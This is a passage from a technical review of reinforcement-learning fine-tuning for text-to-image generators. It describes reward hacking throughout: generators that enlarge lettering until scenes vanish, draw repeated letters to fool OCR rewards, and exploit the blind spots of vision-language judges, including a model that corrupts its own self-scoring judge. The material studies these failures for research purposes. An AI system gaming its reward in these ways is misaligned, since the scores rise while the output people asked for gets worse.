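Adding AdaGRPO to Flow-GRPO raised the overall score and lowered the text score, but the drop in the text score amounts to a single judgment, which is weak evidence of a trade-off.

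All six tuned generators score below the untuned generator in the text category, but across the other nine categories they score above it in 53 of 54 comparisons.

This is good evidence that misspellings persisted, at least as Gemini grades them, but weak evidence that they became more common. *UniGenBench++* reports a text score of 32.18 for the same untuned generator, or 112 correct out of 348. Five of the six tuned generators received only 5 to 8 fewer correct judgments, a difference that could easily be chance.

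The missing spelling check may be only one reason that spelling didn't improve. The training prompts came from a general collection of more than 100,000. If few of them ask for lettering, most training groups contain nothing to spell, and even a judge that caught every misspelling would rarely have any effect.

Training on a preference reward can also change how well a generator spells. In their Pref-GRPO experiments, where a judge compares pictures in pairs, Wang, Li and colleagues report a gain of 12.69% on text. They don't name the baseline, so part of the gain could come from comparison with a differently tuned generator that had become worse at text. Still, a judge that compares two otherwise similar signs may well prefer the one with the correct spelling.

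Newer generators also spell far better than FLUX.1-dev. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o scores 89.24 for text and Nano Banana Pro scores 95.65, while the older SDXL scores 0. The misspellings that remained after Bu and colleagues' training therefore don't reflect a general limit of image generators.

### A reward that reads the sign

The obvious remedy is to reward correct spelling directly. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the lettering in a picture to text, and a fixed rule compares that text with the requested text. Like an object detector, an OCR program isn't a vision-language judge as defined earlier, because it never receives the prompt.

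Liu and colleagues used the reward

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0).

N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text, so it is 6 for a shop sign that should read BAKERY. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recognized text into the requested text.

| Text that the software recognizes | Edit distance | Reward |
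| --- | --- | --- |
| BAKERY | 0 | 1.00 |
| BAKERRY | 1 | 0.83 |
| BAKREY | 2 | 0.67 |
| BUTCHER | 5 | 0.17 |
| BAKERYBAKERY | 6 | 0.00 |

Swapping two letters counts as two edits because this distance has no single operation for a swap. The doubled word, the first section's example of a blind spot, now receives no reward if the software reads both copies.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 20,000 prompts for signs with specified text. Text accuracy on about 1,000 test prompts rose from 59% to 92%. As in the counting experiments, the test used the same scoring method as the reward, so some of the gain may come from lettering that is merely easier for the scoring software to read.

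*TextPecker* (2026) argues that OCR programs and multimodal language models both struggle to perceive fine structural faults in letters. An R with a detached leg may still pass as an R, so the generator loses no reward for the fault. The software can also fail to read a correctly spelled word and lower its reward.

Generators can also exploit rewards based on OCR. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), the reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the correct character, and the generator learned to draw several small copies of the same letter. The researchers then added a penalty based on the number of characters detected. Edit distance already has a similar effect because it counts each extra character the software reads as an error.

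### When the sign takes over the picture

A reward based on edit distance doesn't penalize large letters. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev on an OCR reward with prompts that describe whole scenes, such as a suitcase with a travel sticker on a wooden table in the sunlight. Under Flow-GRPO, the lettering became larger, bolder and straighter, while other parts of the scene shrank or disappeared. In one example, a map became a giant banner with no map elements.

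One set of sample pictures suggests why the lettering grew. A generator trained with GDRO, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues propose, wrote the requested text correctly but at a slant. The Flow-GRPO version had larger, straighter lettering. A person could read both, but the OCR software could not read the slanted text properly and scored it 0.50, while the Flow-GRPO version scored 1.0. The larger lettering is active exploitation, because training reinforces it for raising the score.

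The loss of map elements looks more like passive tolerance. The reward includes nothing about the map, so losing it doesn't lower the score, and a giant banner that fills the picture leaves no room for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes this kind of competition.

As with defects in busy scenes, missing objects can become more common even if the reward neither favors nor penalizes them. Suppose 10% of the starting generator's pictures have oversized lettering, and 80% of those lack a requested object, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall rate of missing objects is then 17%. If each round of ideal training gives pictures with oversized lettering three times the weight of the others, the rate rises to 27.5% after one round and 62.5% after three.

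The two parts may not be completely separate, because text is often easier to read against a plain background. If so, the reward would favor removing the map even when the lettering stayed the same size. One could test this by painting out the map, leaving the lettering unchanged and scoring the picture again, but Wang, Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

Their second experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When they trained the generator on GenEval's object detector, with prompts such as "a photo of two trains", Flow-GRPO tended to produce flat drawings with plain backgrounds. The detail disappeared even though these pictures had no giant lettering to take up space.

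### What people noticed

Wang, Chen and colleagues showed 20 sets of four pictures to 21 people, who chose the best picture in each set for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. The raters could also declare a tie among the three tuned generators. The first column gives OCR scores on the full test set.

| Generator | Best text accuracy | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
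| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among the tuned generators | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Tuning improved spelling, since people hardly ever chose the untuned generator for text accuracy. But most people saw no difference in accuracy among the tuned generators. The OCR score therefore rose from 0.87 to 0.95 with little visible improvement in spelling, while the share of votes for quality fell by more than half.

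These votes probably exaggerate the gap between the methods. Every set included two Flow-GRPO versions, and if they looked alike, they would have split the votes of anyone who liked that style. Together they got 26% of the votes for quality, which is closer to GDRO's 34%. The votes also don't show how many requested objects were missing, which would be easy to count because the prompts name them.

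Wang, Chen and colleagues also had UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, score how well each generator's images matched the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untuned generator got 3.257, GDRO got 3.276 and the earlier Flow-GRPO version got 3.288. That version scored highest, although people ranked it well below the other two. The score reflected the damage only after Flow-GRPO had trained longer, when it dropped to 3.116.

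According to the researchers, more accurate text raises the score at first, but the missing details later outweigh it. So early in training, this judge's score for matching the prompt went up while people found the match worse.

### A penalty on moving away

Liu and colleagues ran their text training with and without a KL penalty. The reward did not include DeQA or ImageReward, the two automatic scores in this table.

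| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| OCR reward, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| OCR reward with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

As in the counting runs, the penalty kept almost all of the gain and prevented the drop in measured quality, but training took longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurred for some prompts.

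The quality scores come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. They show that training on signs did little damage to other pictures, but they don't measure whether the signs displaced the rest of the scene in their own pictures. The training prompts would also have hidden much of that loss, because they followed the template of a sign with specified text and included few other objects.

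Wang, Chen and colleagues don't state whether their Flow-GRPO runs included a KL penalty. The giant lettering may therefore have appeared because there was no penalty, rather than because the penalty failed.

### Training on a fixed set of pictures

GDRO changes the training method but not the reward. Before training, the original generator draws 16 pictures for each prompt, and the OCR software scores them. GDRO then adds noise to these pictures and compares how well the tuned and original generators predict the noise. A picture gets a high "implicit reward" if the tuned generator predicts its noise better, which indicates that the tuned generator has become more likely to draw that picture.

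Training adjusts the generator until the implicit rewards within a group of six pictures match the OCR scores. The program converts the scores into target shares by dividing them by 0.05 and taking exponentials. For the BAKERY prompt, a correct sign scores 0.17 higher than one that reads BAKERRY, so its target share is about 28 times as large. This objective could also make every picture less likely, so an additional term keeps the generator able to reproduce the highest-scoring one.

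GDRO reached an OCR score of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU hours, compared with 59.7 hours for Flow-GRPO. However, GDRO first needs more than 314,000 scored pictures, and it is unclear whether the 29.6 hours include producing them.

The fixed set of pictures might also explain why the lettering stayed smaller. If the original generator rarely drew giant letters, GDRO had few examples of them to reinforce, whereas Flow-GRPO could keep finding larger ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues consider the lack of exploration a limitation because it could make GDRO less effective on rewards that require something new.

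GDRO's results also depend on β, which controls how strongly the method keeps the generator near its starting point. Halving β produced an OCR score of 0.85 within about 100 steps, but the pictures had stripes and their quality collapsed. The published comparison stops at a score of 0.87, so it doesn't show what GDRO's pictures would look like at 0.95.

To compare methods on both spelling and quality, Wang, Chen and colleagues calculated a corrected score,

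r × (u − 3) + 0.2,

where r is the OCR score and u is the average of three UnifiedReward scores. GDRO gets 0.570, the earlier Flow-GRPO version 0.548 and the later one 0.481. The choice of 3 matters a great deal. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, GDRO and the later Flow-GRPO version would be practically tied. The corrected score also puts that later version above the untuned generator, which has 0.449, although people chose the untuned pictures for quality four times as often. The votes are better evidence for GDRO than this score is.

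### Combining rewards

Another option is to add a reward for something important that the existing one ignores. *TextPecker* scores the structure of letters as well as whether the text is correct. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) adds scores for the text's completeness and its similarity to the request, then subtracts a penalty. The completeness score depends partly on the OCR software's confidence, which could favor large, bold letters even more. Both rewards cover the lettering more fully, but neither has a term for the map behind it.

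Bu and colleagues' experiments show what a broader combination can gain and lose. These are their Flow-GRPO results, with coherence scored by UnifiedReward:

| Reward | HPSv3 score | CLIP score | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 13.28 | 0.390 | 3.655 |
| HPSv3 | 14.71 | 0.379 | 3.673 |
| HPSv3 and CLIP | 14.25 | 0.394 | 3.623 |

Training on HPSv3 alone made images match their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP. Adding CLIP to the reward fixed this, but it reduced the gain in HPSv3 by about a third, and coherence ended below its starting level. Spelling, which neither reward measures directly, had not improved by the end of the combined runs.

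For signs, the OCR reward could naturally be combined with a judge of the whole picture. Figures from Wang, Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how this might work with UnifiedReward's score for matching the prompt. From the earlier to the later of the two Flow-GRPO versions, the OCR score rose by 0.083 and the UnifiedReward score fell by 0.172. If UnifiedReward had been weighted at more than about 0.48 times the OCR reward, the later version would have scored lower overall, giving a reason to stop training before the worst of the damage.

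However, changing the weight between the two scores would not have prevented the earlier damage. Both scores rose from the untuned generator to the earlier Flow-GRPO version, so any positive combination of them would have rewarded the change, even though people had already begun to prefer the untuned pictures.

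## What the judges of 2026 still miss

Most judges in the experiments so far were small or are now old, so stronger ones might catch the errors they missed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading vision-language models from early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. When these models scored one picture at a time, about half of the errors did not change the score.

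### Pictures with one added error

The benchmark, called FOCUS, starts from 750 prompts and a good picture for each, generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote instructions for adding a single error to each picture, and the image model made the edit. One edit changed the word "Breathe" on a foggy window to "Braethe". Another added a second banana where the prompt asked for one, and a third flattened a trampoline that should have sagged under a bowling ball.

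People then checked the edits and threw out any that had failed or were too obvious. This left 1,844 pairs with a real error and 519 with a harmless edit that shouldn't affect the score.

FOCUS is close to the painting-out test, except that it adds the defect instead of removing it. The two pictures in each pair are otherwise nearly the same, so it gives cleaner evidence of blind spots than the 202 pairs used to test older rewards. But the defects in FOCUS are subtle by design, so judges' miss rates on it don't apply to everything a generator gets wrong.

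### Scoring one picture at a time

In the plain version of the test, the judges scored each picture from 1 to 5. In the pairwise version, they saw two pictures and could choose either one, call them equally good or reject both. The pairwise columns below come from a version that asked about named qualities, or axes, such as prompt adherence and image quality.

| Judge | Error left the score unchanged | Harmless edit left the score unchanged | Judge failed to choose the clean picture over the flawed one | Harmless edit led to a preference |
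| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 54.7% | 17.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 64.0% | 23.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 68.3% | 25.9% | 81.0% |

Even when the score changed, the judge may not have detected the error, because many of the changes could be instability in the scores. Gemini's score changed for 54% of the errors but also for 45% of the harmless edits. For the other three judges, the gap between the two rates was 9 to 14 points. The gap may also understate detection, because the measure counts changes in either direction and can't show whether errors mostly lowered the score while harmless edits moved it both ways.

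When Gemini was asked for a separate score on each axis, the share of errors that left its score unchanged fell from 46% to 33%. The share of harmless edits that left it unchanged also fell, from 55% to 43%, so most of the improvement may come from scores changing more often. With several scores, there are more chances for at least one to change. If three scores each had an independent 20% chance of changing at random, at least one would change 49% of the time.

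### Which errors were hardest

Violations of physical plausibility, such as the flat trampoline, were the hardest to detect in both single and pairwise judging. Problems with scene coherence, such as a cartoon bridge in a realistic forest, were the easiest.

Judges found text errors particularly hard when they had the clean picture as a reference, which is surprising because they could have compared the lettering directly. However, only 70 of the 332 text pairs contain altered lettering like "Braethe". The others have missing words, wrong labels or problems such as a sign with no board behind it, so the category result is weak evidence about misspelled signs. FOCUS has no category for malformed hands.

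Giving the judges more time to reason didn't reliably help. A medium reasoning setting worked best for single scores on pictures, and low or medium settings generally did better than high for pairwise judging. The rates in the table come from the highest setting, so the same models might do somewhat better with less reasoning.

### Errors the judge mentions but doesn't penalize

Khan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the explanations that the Gemini judge wrote alongside its scores. Some explanations described an error that the score didn't reflect, especially when the judge scored one picture at a time. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so most errors missed in the scores were absent from the explanations too.

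When a judge's explanation identifies an error but its score doesn't reflect it, training doesn't penalize the error, because it uses only the score. An image that misspells "Breathe" as "Braethe" gets the same advantage as a correct image with the same score, even if the explanation mentions the misspelling.

The coarse scale may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that judges answering in words can usually give only yes-or-no answers or a few discrete ratings. In one version of the FOCUS test, the scoring guide allowed a picture with minor issues to score 4. If the clean picture scored 4 because of an odd window frame, the misspelled version could also score 4 without breaking the guide.

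The scale is probably only part of the explanation. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a similar failure in grading student mathematics, where a judge named the key error but still gave too many points. The paper attributes the failure to how the judge turns errors into scores.

A reward could use the probability the judge assigns to each possible score instead of the single score it outputs. Suppose the judge gives a 5 a probability of 0.9 for the clean picture and 0.7 for the misspelled one, with the rest on 4. Both pictures would get a 5, but their expected scores would be 4.9 and 4.7, and group-relative training can magnify that difference. FOCUS compared only the output scores, so it may overstate how often such a reward would produce a tie.

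### Comparing two pictures

Judges were much better at finding errors when they compared pictures in pairs along named axes, but they still failed to choose the clean picture in 18% to 26% of pairs. Without the axes, they failed in 32% to 36%. *GenArena* (2026) also found that the same models agreed with people more often when they compared pictures than when they scored them separately.

When a judge compares a flawed picture with a sound one, it can fail by calling them equal, rejecting both or choosing the flawed one. Only the last would push training toward the flaw, and the published failure rates don't separate the three.

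However, the judges also preferred one picture in 81% to 89% of the pairs with harmless edits, even though they could have called a tie. In training, this would give equally good pictures different advantages. For example, if a judge ranks four equally good pictures by how warm the light is, the warmest wins all three of its comparisons and the coolest wins none. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. All four would have been zero if the judge had called every comparison a tie.

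A judge's random preferences should average out over many groups, but a consistent one, such as favoring busy scenes, would not. *GenArena* found that pairwise judgments were more consistent across repeated runs. This consistency helps when the judge's preference is correct but makes a mistaken preference more harmful.

Pairwise judging also takes more computation. A group of 16 pictures needs 16 single scores but has 120 possible pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) therefore uses single scores as the training reward and adds pairwise preferences only when training the judge. But single scores from an ordinary model can be a poor substitute. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that two pictures of similar quality can get very different scores in separate queries, and that a specially trained judge a quarter of the size of Qwen3-VL-32B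 worked better as a reward.

One training experiment seems to contradict the FOCUS results. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares two reward models built from the same type of vision-language model, one trained on human ratings of single pictures and the other on human choices between two pictures. Training a generator on the ratings-based model gave better pictures with fewer artifacts.

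Both reward models score one picture at a time once trained, so the comparison is between types of human label, not between single and pairwise judging. The report attributes the result to the richer information in absolute ratings. The labeling rules could also have contributed. People choosing between pictures had to prioritize prompt match over structural distortion, so a badly distorted picture could win if it matched the prompt better.

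### Asking narrower questions

The best evidence that current judges work comes from checklists. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer as people on more than 98% of the individual questions in a test with 480 pictures. A judge that misses an error when asked for an overall score may therefore find it when asked about that detail.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses such a checklist as a training reward. Its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. With about 18 questions per picture, that is roughly 1.5 wrong answers per picture. If the reward is the share of questions a picture passes, one detected error lowers it by about 0.056, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.064 that independent mistakes at this rate would produce. Mistakes that are the same for every picture in a group would cancel, so the effective noise may be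 smaller.

Checklists drawn from the prompt can also miss defects in details the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt describes a waving baker with a sign, the questions would cover the baker, the wave and the sign, but probably not the number of fingers.

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested adding a question about whether the picture contains a visible artifact. The test used 356 real photographs and 475 generated pictures with defects that people could easily see, such as extra fingers and fused body parts. The last column shows how often a judge recognized a defect, found it in two different ways and chose the right description.

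| Judge | Flawed pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged | All four questions correct on flawed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen were within two points of one another on plain FOCUS scoring, but their detection rates here range from 5% to 48%. A judge's results on one set of errors are therefore a poor predictor of its results on another.

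If "no artifact" earned a reward of 1 and "artifact" earned 0, then at these rates Gemini 3.1 Pro would give clean pictures an average reward of 0.50 and flawed ones 0.01. GPT-5.4 would give clean pictures 1.00 and flawed ones 0.95, so it would barely discourage malformed hands. Gemini's false alarms would do less harm, unless they fell mostly on one kind of picture, such as those with hands in view.

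The smaller Flash Lite would be the best judge in the table by this measure, with averages of 0.93 and 0.17, but real photographs may be easier to recognize as clean than generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues also used 119 generated pictures without the defect named in the questions. Both Gemini models chose a nonexistent defect or its supposed location at least once on every one of these pictures.

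### Judges released since the FOCUS test

Newer judges have not clearly solved the problem. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 generated pictures of clovers and traffic lights. On clovers whose leaflets people could count reliably, GPT-5.5 gave the right number 59.9% of the time and Claude 57.0%.

These were deliberately hard cases. Across all seven kinds of object studied, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B matched the human count in 96.5% of countable pictures when given examples.

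GPT-5.5 counted about half a leaflet too many on average. An upward bias can be worse than random miscounting because a generator trained on the judge could exploit it. If the prompt asked for four leaflets, a judge that always counted one extra would reward three-leaf clovers and penalize correct ones.

People accepted only 16% of the traffic-light pictures from the generator FLUX.2-dev as valid for counting. They often rejected a picture because it showed several signal heads on one pole. Qwen3.5-27B was asked only for a count, so it had no way to reject malformed traffic lights. It gave the generator's traffic-light pictures a pass rate 74 points higher than people did.

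A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), which tests generators on visual puzzles, GPT-5.5's scores differed from human scores by 9.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*PixelBench* (2026) used the more recent GPT-6 Astra to score pixel art from 0 to 100. Its scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.53 with the consensus of ten human raters, which means the model ordered about 76% of pairs the same way the consensus did, ignoring ties. The test covered only overall quality in one art style, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would detect an extra finger or a misspelled sign.

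### From missed errors to trained generators

Khan and colleagues warn that judges with these blind spots could reinforce errors when used as rewards. This is an inference, because FOCUS didn't train a generator. Its results show that the judges miss errors, the weakest of the three claims in the first section. FOCUS also doesn't report how often the flawed picture scored higher, so it can't show whether any of the judges reward the errors.

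*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model's scores to pick the best of 16 pictures, and compared these picks with pictures from a generator tuned by reinforcement learning. In three other vision-language judgments of the results, including one by a model from a different family and one by a larger model, a wrong picture was far more likely to pass if it came from the best-of-16 set.

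This makes sense if the picker had selected wrong pictures that vision-language models in general rate as correct. All three judges therefore found a smaller gap between the two methods than people did, and switching to another model family or using a larger model did not remove the problem.

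## A generator that judged itself, and what blind raters saw

The judges discussed so far were separate from the generators they trained. A unified model can draw pictures and answer questions about them, so it can supply its own reward. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained such a model on its own scores. The scores rose, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and people who didn't know which model drew each picture noticed the difference.

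*UniCorn* (2026) notes that unified models can often recognize what a picture shows and assess its quality, yet fail to use that knowledge when they generate images. There was therefore some reason to expect that rewarding a model for pictures it recognizes as correct might close this gap.

### How Scale-RAE scores its own pictures

Chen and Pan's main generator was Scale-RAE, introduced earlier that year in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Most generators first generate a compressed code that is good for reproducing pixels but of little use for understanding a picture. Scale-RAE instead generates features in the feature space of SigLIP-2, an image-understanding network. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the prompt, a diffusion transformer with 2.4 billion turns noise into features, and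 a decoder turns the features into a picture.

The language model can also read these features, so it can score a picture before the decoder renders it. It receives the features and the prompt, with a question about whether they match. The score is the logit of the answer "Yes", the raw value from which the model calculates that word's probability.

This score is useful for choosing among the untuned generator's pictures. When Tong and colleagues kept the 4 highest-scoring pictures out of every 8 from a larger version of Scale-RAE, its GenEval result rose from 53.2 to 59.6. Keeping 4 out of every 32 raised it to 64.3.

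Chen and Pan used the same kind of score as a training reward. Each run had 2,000 training steps and used 24,000 pictures, with one photo caption and 12 pictures per step. They repeated every main run with five random seeds and left out the KL penalty.

### A frozen judge and a moving one

Training changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights in the language model and the diffusion transformer. The judge in the frozen version was the language model without its adapter, while the judge in the shared version included the current adapter, so every update to the generator also changed the judge. The generator had the same trainable weights in both versions.

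The program treated each score as a fixed number, so no gradient pushed the shared judge toward higher scores. The judge changed only as a side effect of updates to the generator.

The table shows changes from the untuned generator. DPG-Bench checks a picture against many separate statements drawn from its prompt. The last column shows how much pictures for the same prompt differ, with the untuned generator set to 1.

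| Reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" score, frozen judge | −7.6 points | −3.0 points | 0.91 |
| "Yes" score, shared judge | −9.4 points | −3.9 points | 0.85 |
| Denoising score, frozen | −0.3 points | | 0.60 |
| Denoising score, shared | −0.2 points | | 0.56 |

The judge's score rose in both "Yes" versions, while the average of three outside scorers (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) fell. Chen and Pan call this combination self-verifier capture.

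The denoising runs are controls. Their reward measured how well the generator removed noise added to a finished picture, which involves no question about the prompt. These runs lost far more variety, but their GenEval scores hardly changed. So neither the training procedure alone nor a loss of variety explains the loss of faithfulness.

The pictures also remained coherent. Chen and Pan calculated how probable they were under the untuned generator, and both "Yes" versions fell within the range that covers 95% of that generator's own pictures. In the samples, a cat turns from the window toward the viewer and a white truck becomes a van, but both pictures would look fine to someone who hadn't read the prompt.

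The extra loss of 1.8 GenEval points under the shared judge is weak evidence that sharing made matters worse, because the average scores of comparable runs have standard errors of about 1 point. A fixed set of 300 prompts, each with a good and a bad picture that Chen and Pan prepared before training, provides better evidence. The frozen judge scored the good picture higher 81% of the time throughout, because neither the judge nor the test changed. The shared judge fell from 81% to 63%, and to 59% when the bad picture was a near miss. Chance would be 50%. Sharing weights therefore damaged the judge's ability to tell good pictures from bad ones.

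### The blind comparison

Chen and Pan drew 100 prompts at random, half from GenEval and half from DPG-Bench. For each prompt, raters saw two pictures generated from the same noise, one by the untuned generator and one by a tuned generator, in random left-right order. The tuned generator came from the training run with the median GenEval score, so they didn't choose an unusually bad one.

Four people without expertise in image generation took part. To check their attention, Chen and Pan added 30 catch trials per person, in which one of the two pictures belonged to an unrelated prompt. They excluded one rater who scored below the 80% minimum they had set in advance. The other three together passed 87 of their 90 catch trials. These trials show that the raters read the prompts, but not that they would spot a subtle error.

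With three raters and 100 prompts, each comparison produced 300 judgments. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last column leaves out "cannot tell" answers.

| Question and tuned model | Untuned better | Tuned better | Cannot tell | Untuned share, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match to the prompt, frozen judge | 167 | 79 | 54 | 67.9% (58.8–76.5%) |
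| Match to the prompt, shared judge | 189 | 66 | 45 | 74.1% (65.7–82.2%) |
| Rendering, frozen judge | 107 | 91 | 102 | 54.0% (47.0–61.0%) |
| Rendering, shared judge | 120 | 90 | 90 | 57.1% (49.8–64.4%) |

For faithfulness, most raters favored the untuned picture on 70 prompts and the frozen-judge picture on 24, with no majority on the other six. A split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance.

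Raters got a follow-up question about the type of error only if they had judged the tuned picture less faithful. Anyone who noticed this could have saved time by choosing the tuned picture, which would have made the loss look slightly smaller than it was.

The rendering result is less certain. Both intervals include 50%, but the shared judge's interval barely does. The raters also agreed with each other much less about rendering than about faithfulness, which makes a small difference hard to detect. The study found no clear loss of rendering quality, but it can't rule out a modest one.

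### Which errors the raters reported

In the follow-up question, raters could select more than one type of error. These are the shares of judgments in which they selected each type:

| Error in the tuned picture | Frozen judge (167 judgments) | Shared judge (189 judgments) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action or pose | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Spatial relation | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Scene or context | 28.7% | 31.2% |
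| Color or attribute | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| Count | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| Object category | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Could not describe it | 7.8% | 6.9% |

The most common complaint was about action or pose, which GenEval hardly covers because its prompts deal with objects, counts, colors and positions. GenEval may therefore have missed part of the loss.

The 13.8% figure for count represents 23 judgments, which could come from as few as eight pictures. It isn't the share of pictures with a wrong count. It also doesn't show that wrong counts became more common, because raters never labeled the errors in the 79 cases where the untuned picture was less faithful, and some of those errors may have been wrong counts too. Count errors may also rank low because few of the prompts specified a number.

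Raters were also asked whether either picture in each pair showed visible distortion or artifacts. In the frozen-judge comparison, they flagged the tuned picture in 8.0% of judgments and the untuned one in 6.3%, a difference of only five judgments. In the shared-judge comparison, the rates were 11.3% and 7.3%, with raters flagging only the tuned picture in 27 judgments and only the untuned one in 15. Even if all the judgments were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

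Prompt faithfulness clearly fell, but there is no clear evidence that structural artifacts increased. The artifact rates may be low partly because the pictures are small. Tong and colleagues describe Scale-RAE's pictures as 224 pixels wide, which is small enough to hide a malformed finger.

### Why the KL penalty failed

Chen and Pan also used the shared judge to train the generator at seven KL penalty strengths, from none to β = 1, with five seeds each. Scores are in standardized units, and the last column divides the drop in the outside scorers' scores by the rise in the judge's score.

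| β | Rise in the judge's score | Change in outside scores | Loss per point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.89 | −1.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 3.41 | −0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

A run counted as a success if it raised the judge's score by at least 1.9 and lowered outside scores by no more than 0.17. None of the 35 runs met both conditions. From β = 0.1 to 0.7, a stronger penalty reduced the gain in the judge's score and the loss in outside scores almost in proportion.

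The formula for ideal training predicts this, since a larger β weakens the effect of the judge's scores without changing their order. If the judge scores a cat facing the viewer higher than a cat facing the window, training favors the wrong picture at every β. The penalty doesn't specifically discourage that picture, because the untuned generator already draws cats facing the viewer.

The penalty worked better in the Flow-GRPO experiments because the damage there was to qualities other than the ones being rewarded. The detector and the OCR software mostly rewarded the right counts and spellings, and the penalty could hold the other qualities near their starting level. Scale-RAE instead lost the quality that its judge was supposed to measure.

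However, the sweep is a harsh test of the penalty. It counts learning as successful only if the judge's score rises a lot, even though training was damaging that judge. A run with a smaller rise might have produced better pictures, and the sweep didn't measure GenEval. But there is little reason to expect better pictures, since the outside scores didn't rise at any penalty strength. The sweep also doesn't show how well the penalty would work with a frozen judge.

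### How a frozen judge became outdated

Freezing the judge prevented training from damaging it, but its scores still became less informative. Chen and Pan found that the rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the outside scores on the generator's current pictures fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training, although the judge's accuracy on the 300 fixed pairs stayed the same.

The pictures had changed instead. As in the street-scene example, training had probably removed many of the errors the judge could detect, so it missed most of those that remained.

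Some of the fall may also be statistical, because a correlation weakens when one of the scores varies less. But under a simple linear relationship, the spread of the judge's scores would have to shrink to about a sixth of its original size to explain the whole fall.

As a remedy, Chen and Pan updated the judge on newer pictures over five rounds of 2,000 steps, but the labels came from the judge itself. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within each round. A judge that accepts a cat facing the wrong way will label that picture correct and then learn from the label. Labels from people might work better, but this experiment didn't include any.

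### Outside scores for 1 picture in 16

Chen and Pan's repair starts with a compromise between the two judges, in which the judge shares the generator's changing weights for the first 250 steps and is then frozen. This prevented most of the damage to the judge, but the tuned generator still scored 4.6 points lower on GenEval than the untuned one.

They then had the three outside scorers rate 1 picture in 16. For those pictures, the outside score replaces the judge's. Two further changes improved the results:

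- The judge scores each picture's features at four noise levels, from none to 75%, and adds up the four scores. A picture then has to be recognizable under noise to score well.
- A controller chooses which pictures to send out. It compares the fixed judge with the current language model, whose weights are still changing. When the two diverge most, it sends the 3 pictures out of 12 that the current model overrates most. This happens in about one step out of four. The controller also uses the outside scores to correct the scores of other pictures.

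| Reward for Scale-RAE | Pictures scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | | 0.495 | 76.9 | |
| Fixed judge after 250 steps | None | 0.449 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| The same, with outside scores | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 78.3 | 2.64 |
| Noise levels added | 1 in 16 | 0.585 | 80.5 | 2.88 |
| Controller added | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
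| Outside scorers only | All | 0.515 | 77.8 | 7.43 |
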